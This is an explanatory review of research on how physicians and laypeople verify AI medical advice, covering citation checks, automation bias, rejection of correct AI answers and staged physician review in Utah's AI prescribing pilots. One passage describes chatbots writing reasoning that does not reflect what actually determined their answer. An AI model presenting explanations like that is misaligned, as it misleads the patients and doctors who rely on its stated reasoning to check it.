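In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how well 46 doctors who work in dermatology could check an AI system that cites its sources. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer to each from CORA, which ran on Meta's Llama-4 Scout and displayed passages from guidelines and a textbook. The doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

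Three doctors judged the passages for each of 192 questions. The published percentages imply that CORA got 24 of these questions wrong, and that in 13 of them most of the doctors saw no support for its answer. Checking the citations would therefore have flagged about half of CORA's errors, along with 25 of its 168 correct answers. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct.

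Errors that passed this check often persuaded doctors. When a doctor had started with the right answer and CORA's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when the citations seemed not to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when they seemed to. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have seen support because the answer had already persuaded them.

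Most people don't read the source. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites research in which fewer than 1 percent of people who saw one of Google's AI-written search summaries clicked a link to check it.

The same paper explains why the reasoning a chatbot displays is a weak check. Writing out the reasoning often makes the answer more accurate, but the steps may not describe what determined the answer, and users often see only a summary written by a smaller model. For example, a chatbot might diagnose appendicitis mainly because the patient mentioned a sister who had it, and then write an explanation about where the pain is. A patient who checked every sentence of it would find nothing wrong. Asking again in several new sessions without mentioning the sister would be a better test.

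A faithful explanation can also support a wrong answer. In an experiment the paper describes, some participants saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". The paper compares AI systems to drugs, which doctors can reasonably prescribe without knowing exactly how they work if good clinical studies have shown that patients benefit.

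One experiment seems to contradict that paper's argument. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

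However, GPT-4 also got more cases right when it wrote out its reasoning: 16 of 20, compared with 15 when it gave little explanation and 13 when only the top of its list counted. In the cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 percent of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25 to 31 percent when they saw little or none. So the reasoning probably helped mainly by improving GPT-4's answers, and did little to expose its mistakes.

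The ranked list did worst. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still adopted it 63 to 80 percent of the time, even though the list named four alternatives. This comparison is rough because only a handful of cases had wrong diagnoses, and they weren't the same cases in each format.

### Do people notice when advice is wrong?

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, ran three experiments with 100 laypeople each. Participants read medical questions from an online health platform, with answers from either the platform's doctors or GPT-3, a model now obsolete. Physicians had sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy.

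In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, they rated how trustworthy the answers were, on a scale of 1 to 5, without being told the source. GPT-3's high-accuracy answers averaged 4.26, its low-accuracy answers 4.06 and the doctors' answers 3.85, but the difference between the last two wasn't significant. In the third, the answers were randomly labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or both. The labels had little effect, except that people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's.

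These laypeople may have been less gullible than they seem. The physicians who sorted GPT-3's answers apparently knew that an AI had written them. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors'. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been more accurate than they were labeled. The participants were also imagining someone else's problem and couldn't ask follow-up questions. Still, they rated GPT-3's worse answers almost as highly as its better ones, so their trust was a poor guide to which answers to follow.

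Wrong advice can mislead doctors too, whether it comes from people or machines. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor saw eight cases with advice, and the advice was wrong in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower if they thought it came from AI, but the label did not significantly affect either group's diagnoses.

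Two of the cases came with wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28 percent got both of these cases wrong and 28 percent got both right. Among the less specialised doctors, 42 percent got both wrong and 17 percent got both right. No group worked without advice, so difficult X-rays may have caused some of these mistakes.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which suggests that early success encourages this bias. The researchers gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from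 82 to 46 percent.

Training in the use of AI doesn't prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which Amoei and colleagues cited, was a randomised trial with 44 trained doctors in Pakistan in 2025. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of them did. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. If the three sound recommendations had the same effect in both groups, the overall fall of 14 points means a fall of about 28 points on the other three cases.

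Warning doctors about the particular case seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. Some doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points. The traffic light may work less well on real errors. Other models can probably spot a planted mistake, but models often make the same mistakes naturally, and those could get a green light.

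These experiments also include far more AI errors than a good system would make. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3 percent. In 12 readings, a pathologist became less accurate by adopting the AI's mistake. That is a tenth of the AI's errors and about 0.2 percent of all readings.

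Doctors at work may also copy less than doctors in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. Software could hardly distinguish them, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. But adopting an occasional wrong suggestion would probably not have changed a doctor's notes enough for the software to detect.

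### When do people reject good advice?

Ignoring a correct diagnosis can harm a patient as badly as accepting a wrong one. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 doctors, chosen at random, access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that these doctors scored a median of 76 percent on written cases, and the others 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Scoring by points may have favoured the model. Even so, the doctors seem to have gained little from a tool that outscored them.

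*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did improve with AI help, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with the AI still didn't clearly do better than the AI alone.

In 219 of the doctors' decisions in Chanda's experiment, either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these and the doctor in 48. The doctors then made both kinds of error, rejecting 61 of CORA's correct answers and giving up 17 of their own. They finished with the right answer in 141 of the 219 decisions, whereas accepting CORA's answer every time would have given them 171.

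This fits Zagzebski's argument about track records, because the doctors couldn't reliably tell from checking the citations when CORA was wrong. In 75 decisions, the doctor saw no support for CORA's answer and only one of the two was right. CORA was right in 50 of them. So when a check casts doubt on an AI's answer, going back to your own first guess can make things worse. It is better to get a test that could settle the matter.

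The result doesn't justify accepting every AI diagnosis. CORA answered exam-style questions, and the researchers used only those for which it had found enough relevant text. Counting right and wrong answers also doesn't measure how harmful each mistake would be.

How doctors use AI may affect their ability to check its answers. A doctor who always sees the AI's diagnosis first gets less practice at forming their own, and a trainee may never learn how. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises this concern, but many of the warnings it cites come from opinion pieces and surveys. The trials described here measured how doctors performed when they had AI advice. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to test doctors without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with doctors who hadn't used it.

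### How much checking is enough?

Checking every answer takes a lot of work, so an organisation may check closely at first and less closely later. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes such a plan at Nolla Health, which uses an AI system to write first prescriptions for acne. A physician must approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it. Physicians review the next 400 after patients get them, and then check a weekly sample.

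Suppose the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* prescriptions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence, roughly 3 divided by *n*. The last column of the table assumes that reviewers notice only half of the serious errors.

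| Prescriptions with no serious error found | Highest plausible error rate | If reviewers notice half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 28% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

After 100 prescriptions without a serious error, the system could still be making such errors for up to about one patient in 33. After 500, the limit is about one in 170. The true rate may be much lower, but the last column matters because of automation bias. A physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions may read the next one less carefully, like the radiologists who first received ten correct suggestions.

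Each stage also protects patients less than the one before. Approval in advance can stop a bad prescription, while a later review can only limit the harm. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week, a physician checked 50 of them, and a new fault affected 1 percent, a week's sample would have about a 40 percent chance of including a faulty prescription. On average, the fault would go unnoticed for about two and a half weeks and affect about 25 patients.

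The calculation applies only to the system that wrote the prescriptions. If the company replaced the model after the first 400, a clean record at 500 would include only 100 prescriptions from the new version, so the limit for that version would be 3 percent again. The earlier record is still relevant if the two versions are similar, but it can't show how similar they are. To check, the company could run the old cases through the new model and have physicians review every prescription that changed. Chanda and colleagues tested doctors with a model that clinics can run themselves, partly so that a clinic can keep using the same version.

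The Utah Department of Commerce's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval signed by all parties for changes to Nolla's safety protocol. It also bars the company's terms of use from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's output. Both rules give the company reasons to be careful, but neither provides evidence about how accurate a new version is.

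The inference weakens in the same way when the patients change. Some acne creams, for example, are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 20 of the 500 patients were pregnant and none received the wrong cream, the error rate for pregnant patients could still be as high as 14 percent, even though the limit for patients overall is 0.6 percent.

Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, partly allows for this. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so a clean record with blood pressure pills can't reduce the checks on antidepressants. If physicians find no serious errors in a class, the upper limit on the estimated rate of serious errors for that class is 1.2 percent, though a small group of its patients could still face a much higher risk.

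The state's medical licensing board nevertheless urged Utah to shut the Doctronic pilot down, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. State officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly and consult practising specialists. Vetting can identify a bad plan before anyone is harmed, but only results from patients can show how often the system makes mistakes. Reviewers can also miss mistakes if they read only what the patient told the AI. They can catch a poor choice of medicine, but not a pregnancy the patient never mentioned.
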